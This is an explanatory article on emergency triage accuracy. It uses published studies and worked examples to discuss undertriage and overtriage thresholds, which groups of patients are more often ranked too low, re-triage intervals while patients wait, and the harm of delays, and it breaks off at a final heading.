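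Some ambulance services have in effect raised their threshold for sending patients to trauma centres because places were scarce. *'Endless variation on a theme'*, a comparison of British and foreign triage tools, reports that London and several other British ambulance services revised their tools during the COVID-19 pandemic to avoid overwhelming trauma centres. They kept the revised tools afterwards. The tools may work well, but a service could also keep a tool because nobody has counted the patients it misses.

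### Moving the threshold and judging better

Undertriage can happen because crews set the threshold too high or because they cannot tell severe injuries from minor ones. Suppose that two ambulance services each see 1,000 injured patients, of whom 40 are severely injured. Crews sort the patients by how strongly they suspect a severe injury, and the crews in service B are better at it:

| Crew's suspicion | Service A: severe | Service A: not severe | Service B: severe | Service B: not severe |
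|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Moderate | 12 | 180 | 8 | 100 |
| Slight | 6 | 300 | 2 | 200 |
| None | 2 | 420 | 0 | 620 |

Each service can then choose how far down the list to go:

| Sent to the trauma centre | A: missed | A: needless trips | B: missed | B: needless trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High suspicion only | 20 (50%) | 60 | 10 (25%) | 40 |
| High and moderate | 8 (20%) | 240 | 2 (5%) | 140 |
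| High, moderate and slight | 2 (5%) | 540 | 0 | 340 |

Lowering service A's threshold reduces misses from 20 to 2 but raises needless trips from 60 to 540. No threshold lets service A reach 5% undertriage with fewer than 540 needless trips, while service B reaches 5% with 140.

At R = 19, the threshold is 5%, so service A should send patients with high or moderate suspicion, because 6.3% of the moderate group are severely injured and only 2% of the slight group are. Its undertriage is then 20% even though its threshold is right, since a 5% threshold does not imply 5% undertriage. To meet the 5% undertriage target, service A would have to make 300 more needless trips to catch six more severely injured patients, or 50 per patient, which is worthwhile only if R is above 50.

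### What physicians get wrong

Deepika Mohan's group at the University of Pittsburgh has measured both causes in emergency physicians, who face a later form of the same decision when they must choose whether to transfer a badly injured patient from an ordinary hospital. In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* (2012), Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues asked 168 physicians from hospitals without a Level I or II centre to read 30 cases and describe what they would do. Half of the cases met the College's guidelines for transfer. The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which estimates separately how well a person tells two kinds of case apart and how much evidence the person wants before acting.

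Physicians undertriaged for two reasons. They were only slightly more likely to transfer a patient when the case met the guidelines, and their threshold for transfer was high, so they tended to keep the patient when in doubt. The median physician undertriaged 80% of the severe cases. But in about half of the undertriaged cases, the physician had recognised that the patient should be transferred and first ordered scans, and the researchers counted the delay as a miss. Without those cases the rate would be nearer 40%. Only two of the 168 physicians met the College's benchmarks for both undertriage and overtriage, but each judged only 15 severe cases, so a single miss was enough to fail.

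The answers suggest reasons for each problem. Physicians were more likely to transfer patients with stab or gunshot wounds than patients with blunt injuries, although the researchers had written the cases so that wound type did not affect the need for transfer. Physicians may have discriminated poorly because a gunshot wound looks more like a typical trauma case than a fall does. Thresholds were higher among physicians whose hospital had no affiliation with a trauma centre, and some physicians wrote that they resented guidelines or disliked giving up control of a patient. Hospitals also lose revenue when they transfer patients. R should reflect only the consequences of the two errors, so none of these reasons should affect it.

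Mohan and colleagues argue that the remedy for undertriage depends on its cause. Physicians who judge well but rarely transfer patients need a lower threshold for transfer, while those who transfer readily but judge badly need practice with cases, because pushing them to transfer more would mostly add overtriage. They cite their own analysis of Pennsylvania, in which lowering thresholds enough to meet the College's targets would have increased transfers to trauma centres fivefold.

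Results were better in a newer simulation. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026), 45 physicians worked through a virtual emergency department in which untreated patients got worse and died. They transferred 84% of severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. They may not be better than the doctors in the 2012 study, because the newer study counted a transfer as correct even if scans had delayed it.

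The researchers also compared the simulation with the same physicians' hospital records. Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, those who judged better in the simulation also tended to judge better at work (a correlation of 0.46). Thresholds in the simulation did not correlate significantly with thresholds at work. With only 38 physicians' records the estimates are imprecise, but the result makes sense if a threshold depends partly on the hospital. In a simulation, physicians don't have to arrange a helicopter or deal with a colleague on the phone who may object. If so, training on simulated cases could improve judgment more reliably than it changes thresholds.

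### How well field triage performs

Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review of the American guidelines that found undertriage of 14–34% and overtriage of 12–31% across all ages. Even the lowest undertriage rate is nearly three times the 5% target. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies from various countries that found much wider ranges, 1–72% for undertriage and 19–79% for overtriage. Some of that spread must come from differences in how researchers define the rates.

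The Korean paper also cites an earlier validation by Newgard's group, in which the guideline then in use had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 68.7%. Its undertriage was therefore 14.2%. Its overtriage was 31.3% when measured as a share of patients without severe injuries, which meets the 35% target.

These figures all concern earlier versions of the guideline. There seems to be no large validation of the 2021 version as a whole, although the panel had evidence on many of the individual criteria. The nearest substitute is *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, a study of 281,268 patients in Ontario, where the new criteria were based on the 2011 American version. Undertriage fell by 15.2% when Ontario adopted them and then rose by 2.4% a year, possibly because crews paid close attention to the criteria just after their training and less as time went on.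 At that rate the gain would disappear in six or seven years.

A new guideline also takes time to reach ambulances. After the 2006 American version came out, only 17% of states fully adopted it, and 61% used an older version or a different protocol.

### What overtriage costs

The College's 2014 standards describe overtriage as having "minimal adverse medical consequences" and treat it mainly as a problem of cost and workload. This is plausible for the overtriaged patient. A trauma centre can treat a broken wrist, and some overtriaged patients turn out to need the centre: 21 of 102 overtriaged Swedish patients needed an emergency intervention. The main harm to the patient is a longer journey and perhaps a hospital bed far from home.

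The costs fall mostly on others. *‘Endless variation on a theme’* reports that, according to economic evaluations, triage with high sensitivity is not cost-effective because it sends so many patients to trauma centres needlessly. Service A needed 50 needless trips to catch each extra severe injury. Suppose that 10% of severely injured patients die at an ordinary hospital and 8% at a trauma centre, the same one-fifth reduction as in the large American study. Preventing one death would then require taking 50 more severely injured patients to the centre, along with 2,500 others. If each of the others costs $3,000 more to treat there, preventing that death costs $7.5 million. The 10% and the $3,000 are invented, but a service with a low base rate and moderate discrimination will face a similar calculation.

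*An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) modelled an English trauma system to compare nine triage tools, because the best balance between sensitivity and specificity was unknown. Fuller and colleagues later tested tools on English patients and identified four as optimal, each with a different balance between undertriage and overtriage. They say that the choice among the four depends on the base rate and on how one values each error, and that earlier economic studies would favour the tool that experts had designed for high specificity. The American panel, by contrast, made reducing undertriage an important goal of its 2021 revision, a disagreement that is in large part about R.

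Overtriage can also harm other patients. The College accepts that it can reduce survival in a disaster, when many injured people arrive at once, but a busy Saturday night differs from a disaster only in degree. Its 2014 standards allow a trauma centre to turn ambulances away up to 5% of the time, or about 440 hours a year, and a severely injured patient turned away is in the same position as one the crew undertriaged. A direct test of whether overtriage is harmless would compare how severely injured patients fare when a centre is full of minor injuries and when it is not, but the College cites no such comparison beside its claim.

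The capacity problem would be largest if a country met the undertriage target. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) estimates that more than a third of major trauma patients in US emergency departments were undertriaged, and that Level I and II centres would need 51.5% more capacity to take them all, which the researchers consider infeasible. That estimate covers only patients who needed a trauma centre, and the needless transfers that would come with them would take up more places.

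## Which patients are ranked too low

The miss rates so far are averages, and some kinds of patient are missed more often than others. Triage relies on signs seen in typical cases, such as chest pain in a heart attack, fever in an infection, and a fast pulse in blood loss. These signs are useful because most people with the condition have them, but a patient without them looks like one of the many who can wait.

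### Heart attack without chest pain

The standard example is heart attack patients without chest pain. *Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (Canto, Shlipak and colleagues) covers 434,877 heart attack patients, one third of whom had no chest pain. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, 23% of the patients without chest pain died in hospital, against 9.3% of those with it. The patients without chest pain were also older on average (74 against 67), and more of them were women (49% against 38%), had diabetes (33% against 25%) or had earlier heart failure (26% against 12%). Cardiovascular Business, a trade magazine, describes a later analysis of 1,143,513 patients in which women were again more likely than men to have no chest pain. The share of patients without chest pain has not changed much since, and *Clinical profile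 of acute myocardial infarction* (de Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts it at around 30%. A registry of confirmed cases may understate the share, since it leaves out patients whose heart attack nobody recognised.

Patients without chest pain were older and sicker to begin with, so the difference in deaths does not measure the harm of being missed. *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* tried to estimate that harm separately. It covers 5,418 calls to emergency and non-emergency lines about people who went into hospital with a heart attack within a day. An emergency ambulance went to 90% of the patients with chest pain but only 40% of those without. The researchers estimated that sending an ambulance to every patient without chest pain would not have improved their survival, but that also giving aspirin to every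 such patient the crews carried would have cut deaths within 30 days from 12.8% to 7.4%. These are statistical estimates, not trial results, but they suggest that an ambulance helps little if the crew also fails to suspect a heart attack.

Other emergencies vary even more in how they look. The Kaiser Permanente study *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* lists the main complaints of 5,929 patients and the level nurses gave them:

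| Diagnosis | Typical complaint | Patients with that complaint | Patients placed in level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a clear electrocardiogram sign | Chest pain | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Torn aorta | Chest pain | 47.9% | 30.4% |
| Bleeding around the brain | Headache | 45.8% | 39.2% |

Across the three conditions, nurses placed more patients in level 3 when fewer had the typical complaint. That is too few conditions to prove a rule, and some patients with a brain bleed reported no headache because they arrived unconscious, and nobody would overlook an unconscious patient.

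Some textbook cues are also weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. *Clinical Impact of Atypical Chest Pain and Diabetes Mellitus* cites a review in which pain spreading to the right arm or shoulder was stronger evidence of a heart attack (a likelihood ratio of 4.7) than pain spreading to the left arm (2.3), which is the pattern nurses learn.

### Normal readings in sick people

Checking vital signs is supposed to catch patients whose symptoms are misleading, but age and medicines can keep those signs normal. Nguyen explains that older people with an acute illness often have little or no fever, and may be confused instead of reporting a problem in one part of the body. Their breathing also speeds up less when their oxygen is low. Many older people take beta blockers for their hearts, and these drugs blunt the body's response to inflammation and infection, according to PSNet, a patient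 safety website run by an American federal agency.

Suppose a 40-year-old and an 82-year-old arrive with the same pneumonia. Both have a cough and need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which makes them level 3 on the Emergency Severity Index. The younger patient has a heart rate of 118, over the limit of 100, so the nurse considers level 2. The older patient takes a beta blocker, which slows the heart, and has a heart rate of 88, 19 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of 93%. These are all within the limits, so the patient stays at level 3 despite being less able to survive the infection.

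Allowing for the patient's medicines at step D helps only if the nurse knows what the patient takes. The Emergency Nurses Association also warns that injured people over 55 can have poor circulation despite normal vital signs. The American trauma guideline allows for this by setting a higher minimum blood pressure from age 65, but the Emergency Severity Index uses the same limits for all adults.

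Abdominal pain combines both problems, because it has many harmless causes and older people often lack the signs that point to the dangerous ones. The Emergency Nurses Association cites a Korean study, *Factors associated with the undertriage of patients with abdominal pain* (Oh and Kim, 2021), for an undertriage rate of up to 31% among patients with abdominal pain and 52.1% among those over 80. The conditions staff most often missed included gallbladder disease, appendicitis, a blocked bowel and ectopic pregnancy. PSNet reports that nearly half of older patients who arrive with acute abdominal pain need admission and about a third need surgery. It recommends giving them a higher priority even if the examination is reassuring.

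### Older people

The figure of 52.1% suggests that nurses overlook old people in general. The best evidence on the Emergency Severity Index is more complicated. Nguyen compared 287,140 visits by adults under 65 with 49,731 visits by people of 80 or over, all at one Boston hospital. A patient counted as critically ill if they died in the hospital or went to intensive care within 24 hours:

| | Age 18–64 | Age 80 and over |
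|---|---|---|
| Critically ill, share of all visits | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Critically ill patients placed in levels 3–5 | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Critically ill, share of the patients in levels 3–5 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Missed critical illness, per 100 visits | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Other patients correctly placed in levels 3–5 | 69.0% | 48.8% |

Nurses missed a slightly smaller share of critically ill patients among those over 80 than among younger patients. But critical illness was three times as common in the older group, so an older patient in the waiting room was four times as likely as a younger one to be a missed case. Nurses kept the miss rate down by assigning level 1 or 2 to many older patients, including about half of those who were not critically ill. The levels also distinguished critically ill patients from others less accurately in the older group, with an AUC of 0.754 against 0.818 in the younger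 group. This difference was 0.016 among patients who came by ambulance and 0.084 among those who walked in.

Expert reviewers have found far more undertriage. In *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2014), two experts reread the triage notes of patients aged 65 or over in Basel, Switzerland, and judged that nurses had ranked 22.5% of the patients too low and only 2.9% too high. The Swiss figure includes every departure from the algorithm, even a wrong guess about the number of tests a patient would need, while Nguyen counted only patients who died or needed intensive care.

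In trauma, ambulance crews seem to miss more of the older patients and those with other illnesses. *Right patient to the right place* studied 3,017 severely injured patients in a South Korean province, of whom 489 (16%) did not reach the regional trauma centre. The missed patients were 59 years old on average, against 51 for the others. The miss rates calculated from its counts were 22% for women and 14% for men, and 21% for patients with other illnesses and 12% for those without. The missed patients were also more alert, which probably made them look less badly hurt. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, injuries in older people are often worse than the accident would suggest. For example, a fall from standing height can break an old person's pelvis.

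### Children

PSNet's *Safety of the Manchester Triage System to detect critically ill children* (2016) summarises a study of more than 50,000 consecutive emergency visits by children under 16. Nurses had undertriaged almost a third of the children who went to intensive care. The risk was higher for babies under three months, children with chronic conditions, children sent by a specialist or ambulance service, and those who arrived in the evening or at night. Young babies can't describe their symptoms and show few signs of illness, so nurses miss serious illness in them for much the same reasons as in old people. The higher risk for children sent by a specialist or ambulance service is more surprising, because another professional had already judged them ill enough to send.

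Kaiser Permanente's study of children's visits, *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, found the opposite age pattern, with more undertriage from age six upwards. Both results can be right, because the American study counted every visit in which a child needed more than the nurse had predicted, while the Manchester figure covers only children in intensive care. The American index also gives at least level 2 to any baby in the first four weeks of life with a temperature above 38 °C. Undertriage in the American study was also more common among boys, children with other illnesses, and Asian, Black and Hispanic children.

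### Race, sex and illness in the Kaiser Permanente data

The largest set of results by patient group comes from Sax and colleagues, who applied their definitions of mistriage to 5.3 million adult visits. They estimated the relative risk of each error after adjusting for the hospital, the patient's vital signs and the other characteristics:

| Group, and whom it is compared with | Undertriage | Overtriage |
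|---|---|---|
| Black patients, with White patients | +18.5% | +4.6% |
| Black men, with White women | +41.0% | +9.9% |
| Patients outside the Kaiser health plan, with members | +15% | +10% |
| Patients taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (a diabetes tablet), with others | +30.3% | −10% |
| Patients with many other illnesses, with those who have few | +22.4% | −17% |
| Patients in intensive care in the past 30 days, with others | +36.7% | −4% |
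| Women, with men | −19% | −6% |
| Patients aged 80 or over, with those aged 18–29 | −34% | −30% |

These relative risks are for an uncommon error. Nurses undertriaged 3.1% of visits by White patients, so an 18.5% higher risk means about six more undertriaged visits in every 1,000. The gap was wider before adjustment, when nurses had undertriaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients.

Some serious treatments did not raise the risk of undertriage. Patients on chemotherapy had a 14% lower risk, and immune-suppressing drugs made no clear difference. Nurses learn that fever during chemotherapy is an emergency, which probably protects those patients. They have no such rule for diabetes drugs, although these can cause the low blood sugar that led to many of the undertriaged level 3 visits.

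Sax and colleagues found more undertriage and more overtriage among Black patients, which suggests that nurses distinguish urgent from non-urgent cases less accurately when the patient is Black. A higher threshold for Black patients would mean more undertriage but less overtriage. The same goes for men and for patients outside the health plan, whose medical history the hospital is less likely to have on file. If nurses do judge these patients less accurately, better information would help the patients more than telling nurses to be cautious about them.

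Patients who take diabetes drugs, have other illnesses or were recently in intensive care are undertriaged more often and overtriaged less often. Nurses may be too strict with these patients, but the same pattern would appear if nurses judged them as well as anyone else and they had more emergencies. This is because Sax and colleagues compared undertriaged visits with correctly triaged ones, not with other urgent visits.

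### When treatment decides who was urgent

The argument about race relies on software that infers urgency from the care a patient received, but doctors may not treat equally ill patients equally. If they order fewer tests for Black patients, some whom the nurse correctly placed in level 3 would have only one type of test, and the software would count them as overtriaged. If doctors also gave Black patients fewer critical treatments, the software would miss some who had been ranked too low. The true gap in undertriage would then be wider than 18.5%, and the true gap in overtriage would be narrower than 4.6% or would disappear.

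The 4.6% difference in overtriage amounts to about 12 visits in every 1,000, so a small bias could produce all of it. The whole difference would be an artefact if, in that many visits by Black patients, doctors left out a second type of test that they would have ordered for a White patient. Black patients would then have more undertriage but no more overtriage, which fits a higher threshold much better than noisier judgement. The evidence that nurses rank Black patients too low is therefore fairly strong, since this kind of bias would only hide part of the problem, but the evidence that noisier judgement is the cause is weak.

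Studies that look only at the assigned level avoid this difficulty, but their results may reflect differences in how ill the patients were. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in American veterans' hospitals in which nurses gave Black patients, especially Black men, less urgent levels than White patients. The nurses may have applied a higher threshold to Black patients, or the Black patients may have been less ill. Asking nurses to rate identical written cases that differ only in the patient's race would solve both problems, although nurses may rate written cases differently from real patients. Training can also pass on bias. The association acknowledges that some practice cases in the previous edition of its handbook reinforced bias and handled abnormal vital signs badly, particularly those about sepsis and anxiety.

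*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, the study of 74,564 children's behavioural health visits mentioned earlier, found almost no difference in undertriage by race (8.1% for Hispanic, 8.3% for Black and 8.5% for White patients). Families who preferred to speak Spanish had more undertriage than those who preferred English (10.4% against 8.3%) and less overtriage (53.4% against 57.4%). This fits a higher threshold for rating their children as urgent, or a sicker group of children. If nurses were guessing because they understood these families less well, both kinds of error would be expected to rise. Among Kaiser's adults, though, patients whose first language was not English had slightly fewer errors of both kinds.

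Reference standards can also mislead about old age. Whether a very frail patient goes to intensive care depends partly on the patient's wishes and whether treatment would help, so an outcome based on intensive care admission may miss some old people who were gravely ill. Nguyen found the same loss of accuracy with age when counting only deaths, so admission decisions are unlikely to explain all of it.

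### What researchers have tried

Training triage nurses in Basel did not measurably reduce undertriage. Grossmann and colleagues gave every triage nurse a one-hour session that used real cases to show how nurses had undertriaged older patients. Undertriage was 22.5% before the session and 24.2% a year later. The study was only big enough to detect a fall of about half, so a small benefit is possible. But the nurses already knew most of the material, scoring 4.9 out of 6 on a test before the session and 5.3 after it.

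The problem was incomplete assessment at the triage desk. Of the 176 patients placed in level 3 in the second period, only 28 had a full set of vital signs, mostly because nurses had not counted the breathing rate. Counting takes a minute, and no device in the department did it automatically. When nurses did count it, the odds of a correct level were 4.5 times as high. Nurses who count may also be more careful in other ways, so the count itself may not explain the whole difference.

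A simpler idea is to move everyone above a certain age up one level. Kemp, Alakare and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of age adjustment on two triage methods*, tested this retrospectively on more than 13,000 visits to three Finnish emergency departments. With the Emergency Severity Index and a cut-off of 80, the AUC for death within 30 days rose from 0.68 to 0.77, and for hospital admission from 0.66 to 0.72. Prediction of intensive care did not improve (0.82 before, 0.78 after). Prediction of death within three days did not improve reliably either, but only 40 patients died that soon. Old people are more likely to die within a month whatever brings them to hospital, so adding age to any score will improve its prediction of that outcome, but this does not show that they need a doctor within ten minutes.

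Nguyen's figures from Boston allow a rough estimate of the rule's effects there. Of the 21,194 visits by patients over 80 in level 3, about 700, or 3.3%, involved a critical illness. For adults under 65, the share was 0.9% in level 3 and 7.2% in level 2, so a patient over 80 in level 3 is at much higher risk than a younger patient in the same level, but at less than half the risk of a younger patient in level 2. Moving all these older patients up would add about 29 patients without a critical illness to level 2 for each one with it. By the reasoning used for trauma, this is worthwhile only if a missed critical illness is at least 29 times as bad as a needless level 2 rating. It would also push younger level 2 patients further back in the queue.

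Medical records could help identify the older patients most at risk. Sax and colleagues suggest an automatic flag for patients who take insulin or have recently been in intensive care, but they did not test one. Short questionnaires have been tested. Nguyen cites a study of patients over 65 in which a seven-question frailty test predicted intensive care better than the Emergency Severity Index did. Nguyen also cautions that none of the Boston results show that a special flag or threshold for older patients would improve their outcomes.

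Another approach is to give the decisive test early, whatever the patient's triage level. All of the Kaiser departments let the triage nurse quickly start an electrocardiogram for a possible heart attack. In the 2025 study, undertriaged heart attack patients got an electrocardiogram as fast as other heart attack patients, in under five minutes. There was no such shortcut for a torn aorta, and undertriaged patients with that condition waited nine minutes longer for a scan to be ordered and stayed in the department about an hour longer.

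The result for heart attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the software counts a patient as undertriaged if the nurse chose level 2 and the patient then reached the heart catheter laboratory within an hour. Staff had therefore recognised and treated many of the "undertriaged" patients very quickly. At least 939 of the 2,175 undertriaged patients across the three conditions were in level 2. A protocol that begins when a nurse suspects a heart problem may also do little for the one in five of these patients whose main complaint was not chest pain.

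## Patients who get worse while waiting, and scheduled re-triage

A triage level is a forecast that a nurse makes in a few minutes, and it can be wrong two hours later even if it was right at first. A man with abdominal pain may have an inflamed appendix that bursts while he waits, and a vomiting child may stop vomiting and fall asleep. The longer patients wait, the less reliable their triage levels become, so a department with long waits has to re-triage them, which means assessing them again and changing their priority if their condition has changed. Re-triage also helps staff notice patients whom the first nurse misjudged.

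### How re-triage is meant to work

The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale specifies how often nurses should reassess waiting patients. Murray, Bullard and Grafstein (2004), in *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale Implementation Guidelines*, kept the intervals from the original 1999 guidelines. Level 1 patients have a nurse with them continuously. Nurses should reassess level 2 patients every 15 minutes, level 3 every 30, level 4 every 60 and level 5 every 120.

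These intervals are also the scale's maximum waits, so a level 3 patient's first reassessment falls due after 30 minutes, when a doctor should already have seen the patient. A department that met all its limits would hardly ever need to re-triage anyone, so the schedule matters mainly when the department has fallen behind and its nurses have the least time. Murray and colleagues intended this, as they considered the maximum waits rarely achievable and often outside a department's control, and wanted staff to focus on making unavoidable delays safe.

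How thoroughly the nurse reassesses a patient depends on the complaint, the first level and any change the patient reports. Suppose a woman with normal vital signs has new abdominal pain that she rates at 6 out of 10, which makes her level 3. Half an hour later she rates the pain at 8 and looks worse. New, severe pain from inside the abdomen is level 2, so she now goes ahead of the level 3 patients, and her next check is due in 15 minutes. The nurse records level 2 as a separate "reassessment acuity level" and keeps the first score, so the hospital can count how often patients move to a more urgent level while they wait.

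The nurse should also tell patients and their companions to come back to the desk if anything gets worse. *Triage and Waiting Room Monitoring* (2016), a policy of the Manitoba health authority Southern Health-Santé Sud, uses the Canadian intervals. It adds that nurses should reassess people who keep coming back or become agitated, since they may be having trouble explaining what has changed.

The Emergency Severity Index sets no intervals for reassessment. The Emergency Nurses Association allows a nurse to amend a level only until a physician or other senior clinician has evaluated the patient, because the index predicts risk and resources at the first encounter rather than tracking how ill someone is over time. Its handbook says that the level should change only to a more urgent one, with a note of what changed and what the nurse did about it. A patient who improves keeps the old level.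 This protects patients from pressure to downgrade them when the department is full, but it also means that levels can only become more urgent.

### How often anyone looks again

The Canadian schedule takes a lot of work. The table gives an invented waiting room with 24 patients:

| Level | Reassess every | Patients waiting | Checks due per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 minutes | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 10 | 20 |
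| 4 | 60 minutes | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 24 | 38 |

If each check takes three minutes, the 38 checks need 114 minutes of nursing time every hour, which would occupy nearly two nurses full-time. Such waiting rooms are fairly common. In *Are wait times to physician initial assessment (PIA) meeting the CTAS recommendations?*, Shum and Salehi (2018) analysed 65,208 visits to a Toronto hospital in 2015 and found that fewer than half of the patients in levels 1 to 4 saw a doctor within the recommended time.

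Hospitals seem to miss even much looser schedules. *Reassessing Patients in the Emergency Department Waiting Room* (Minaghan, 2026) describes a project at a large American teaching hospital that asked staff to recheck vital signs every four hours. An audit found that 22% of the visits it checked had a documented reassessment, although most staff who answered a survey said they took part and generally rated the process as effective. Some checks may have gone unrecorded.

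Missed checks lengthen the time before anyone notices that a patient has got worse. If a patient is equally likely to get worse at any moment and nurses do every check on time, they notice after half an interval on average, or 15 minutes at level 3. If they do each check with probability c, independently of the others, the average becomes T × (1/c − 1/2), where T is the interval. At level 3 this is 45 minutes if nurses do half of the checks and 105 minutes if they do a quarter.

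A Spanish hospital provides figures by level. Selva-Medrano, Laredo-Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Nurse-Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, studied 493,211 visits between 2018 and 2023 and counted a re-evaluation whenever a visit had more than one triage record:

| Level | Minutes from triage to the doctor's first entry (average) | Entry within the target time | Visits with a re-evaluation |
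|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 23.8% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 44 | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 50 | 74.3% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 61 | 88.1% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 81 | 90.4% | 13.9% |

About one visit in eight included a re-evaluation. Under the Canadian rules, a level 3 patient who waited the average 50 minutes would have been due one check, but only 17.2% of level 3 patients had one at any point in their stay. The recorded times probably overstate the delay for the sickest patients because, as the researchers suggest, doctors treat level 1 patients before writing anything down.

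There is little evidence on how often re-triage changes a patient's level. In *Factors related to changes in severity among adult and older adult patients*, a study at an outpatient clinic in Thailand, nurses rated 421 patients twice with the Emergency Severity Index while they waited. Most patients kept the same level, and increases in severity were more frequent among older adults. Outpatients are presumably less ill than emergency department patients, so changes are probably more common in emergency departments.

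Re-triage could also correct first ratings that were wrong. The Irish public health service's *National Clinical Audit of Emergency Department Triage Report 2023* (HSE, 2023) checked samples of records against the Manchester charts. Nurses had undertriaged 9% of patients, and 61% of those were in category 3 when they belonged in category 2. Category 3 holds 52% of all patients, so roughly one in ten of them should have been in category 2. A nurse who reassesses category 3 patients may therefore find more who were rated wrongly at first than who have got worse while waiting.

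### An average delay of eight minutes

*Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) examined whether triage errors were associated with delays in 5,315,081 adult visits to the same 21 Kaiser Permanente departments. After adjustment for differences between patients, high-acuity patients whom nurses had undertriaged, or ranked too low, had an 8-minute delay in care compared with those ranked correctly. Overtriaged low-acuity patients had a 3-minute delay and stayed in the department 42 minutes longer than correctly ranked low-acuity patients. Intensive care admission and short-term death were secondary outcomes, but the study's abstract gives no results for either.

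A patient with a higher priority can wait longer, probably because levels 4 and 5 have a separate fast track. A patient with a sprained wrist who is assigned level 3 misses the fast track, joins the slower main queue and may have tests that a fast-track clinician would not have ordered. Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* adds that these patients also slow down care for the sicker people in the main queue.

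The burden on the department looks modest. In the group's earlier study, 7% of all visits were by patients in level 2 or 3 who used no resources. If the overtriaged low-acuity group is about that size, the extra 42 minutes per visit add up to roughly 260,000 hours over five years. For a department that sees about 140 adults a day, that is seven hours a day, or one bed for a nursing shift.

The 8-minute average difference is harder to interpret, because it could mean that everyone in the undertriaged group waited 8 minutes longer, or that one patient in 15 waited two hours longer and the rest no longer at all. Waiting times usually have a long tail, and the Spanish figures show one. The standard deviation of the level 2 wait was 49 minutes, larger than the average of 44. Since waits cannot be negative, this means some patients waited much longer than most.

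The study also leaves out some of the patients whom undertriage could have hurt most. It covers the same departments and years as the group's 2023 study, with only 95 fewer visits, so it almost certainly also excludes people who left before a clinician saw them. The average would then omit an undertriaged patient who gave up after five hours and collapsed at home.

Staff may also correct a wrong level without changing the record. In *Risk in the Waiting Room*, a physician writing for JournalFeed, a site that summarises research for emergency doctors, suggests that a nurse who sees that a patient is ill will fetch a doctor whatever the assigned level. The physician calls this a hunch, but it would explain why such serious errors caused so little delay on average. If so, the 8 minutes reflect both triage and the staff's corrections of its mistakes, and a department with fewer nurses could not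 expect the same result.

The delay from a wrong level also depends on the queue, and there is no delay when nobody else is waiting. In the Spanish hospital, level 3 patients waited on average only six minutes longer than level 2 patients, close to the American figure.

### When waiting kills

*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* cites estimates that 0.5% to 2% of patients with a tear in the part of the aorta nearest the heart die in each hour after symptoms begin. At that rate, an 8-minute delay would kill between one in 1,500 and one in 375 of them, and a two-hour delay between one in 100 and one in 25. If the risk grows steadily, delaying every patient by 8 minutes causes as many deaths as delaying one patient in 15 by two hours. A department could only fix the first problem by speeding up care for the whole group, while fixing the second requires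 finding the few patients whom everyone has overlooked.

Simon Jones and colleagues studied emergency patients with all conditions in England. They reported in the *Emergency Medicine Journal* in 2022 that one extra patient died within 30 days for every 82 admitted patients who reached a ward later than six to eight hours after arrival. Many of these patients had already seen a doctor and were waiting for a bed, so the figure reflects the harm of hospital crowding more than that of a low triage level. Patients who wait longest for a bed may also differ in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

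In *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, South African staff told researchers many stories of patients triaged green, the lowest priority, who had died in the waiting area or after being sent home. The staff blamed inexperienced nurses who relied too heavily on vital signs, and hurried triage by people who wanted to clear the queue and go home. These stories don't show how often such deaths happen, and staff remember deaths better than green patients who were fine.

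The best-known Canadian case involved a different failure. Brian Sinclair, a 45-year-old Indigenous man who used a wheelchair, went to the emergency department of Winnipeg's Health Sciences Centre in September 2008 with a blocked catheter. He spoke to an aide at the triage desk, but nobody registered him and no nurse assessed him. Staff found him dead in the waiting room 34 hours after he arrived. He had died of a treatable infection. An inquest under Judge Timothy Preston reported in 2014.

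Sinclair never had a triage level, so he was not undertriaged, no reassessment interval applied to him, and a study of triage records would not include him. The Manitoba policy, which lists 12 of the inquest's recommendations as its basis, therefore has rules that do not depend on the computer queue. The triage nurse looks at everyone within five minutes of arrival. Every 15 minutes, someone scans the waiting room for people who have not registered. At least every three hours, staff ask each person there why they came and record the answer. Under the last rule alone, staff would have spoken to Sinclair about 11 times. Southern Health-Santé Sud's *Triage Record Audit Criteria for CTAS Levels I to V* (2024) also has auditors check that the first look and the first reassessment took place.

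Even patients who register spend some time without a triage level. The HSE audit found that Irish departments triaged 37% of patients within 15 minutes by day and 42% by night, against a standard of 95%. *A determination of emergency department pre-triage times* timed 536 people arriving at an emergency department on foot or by car. Those later assigned level 3 had waited a median of 11.4 minutes for triage, more than a third of the 30 minutes the Canadian scale allows them. Another 11 people left without being triaged.

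### Three ways of watching a queue

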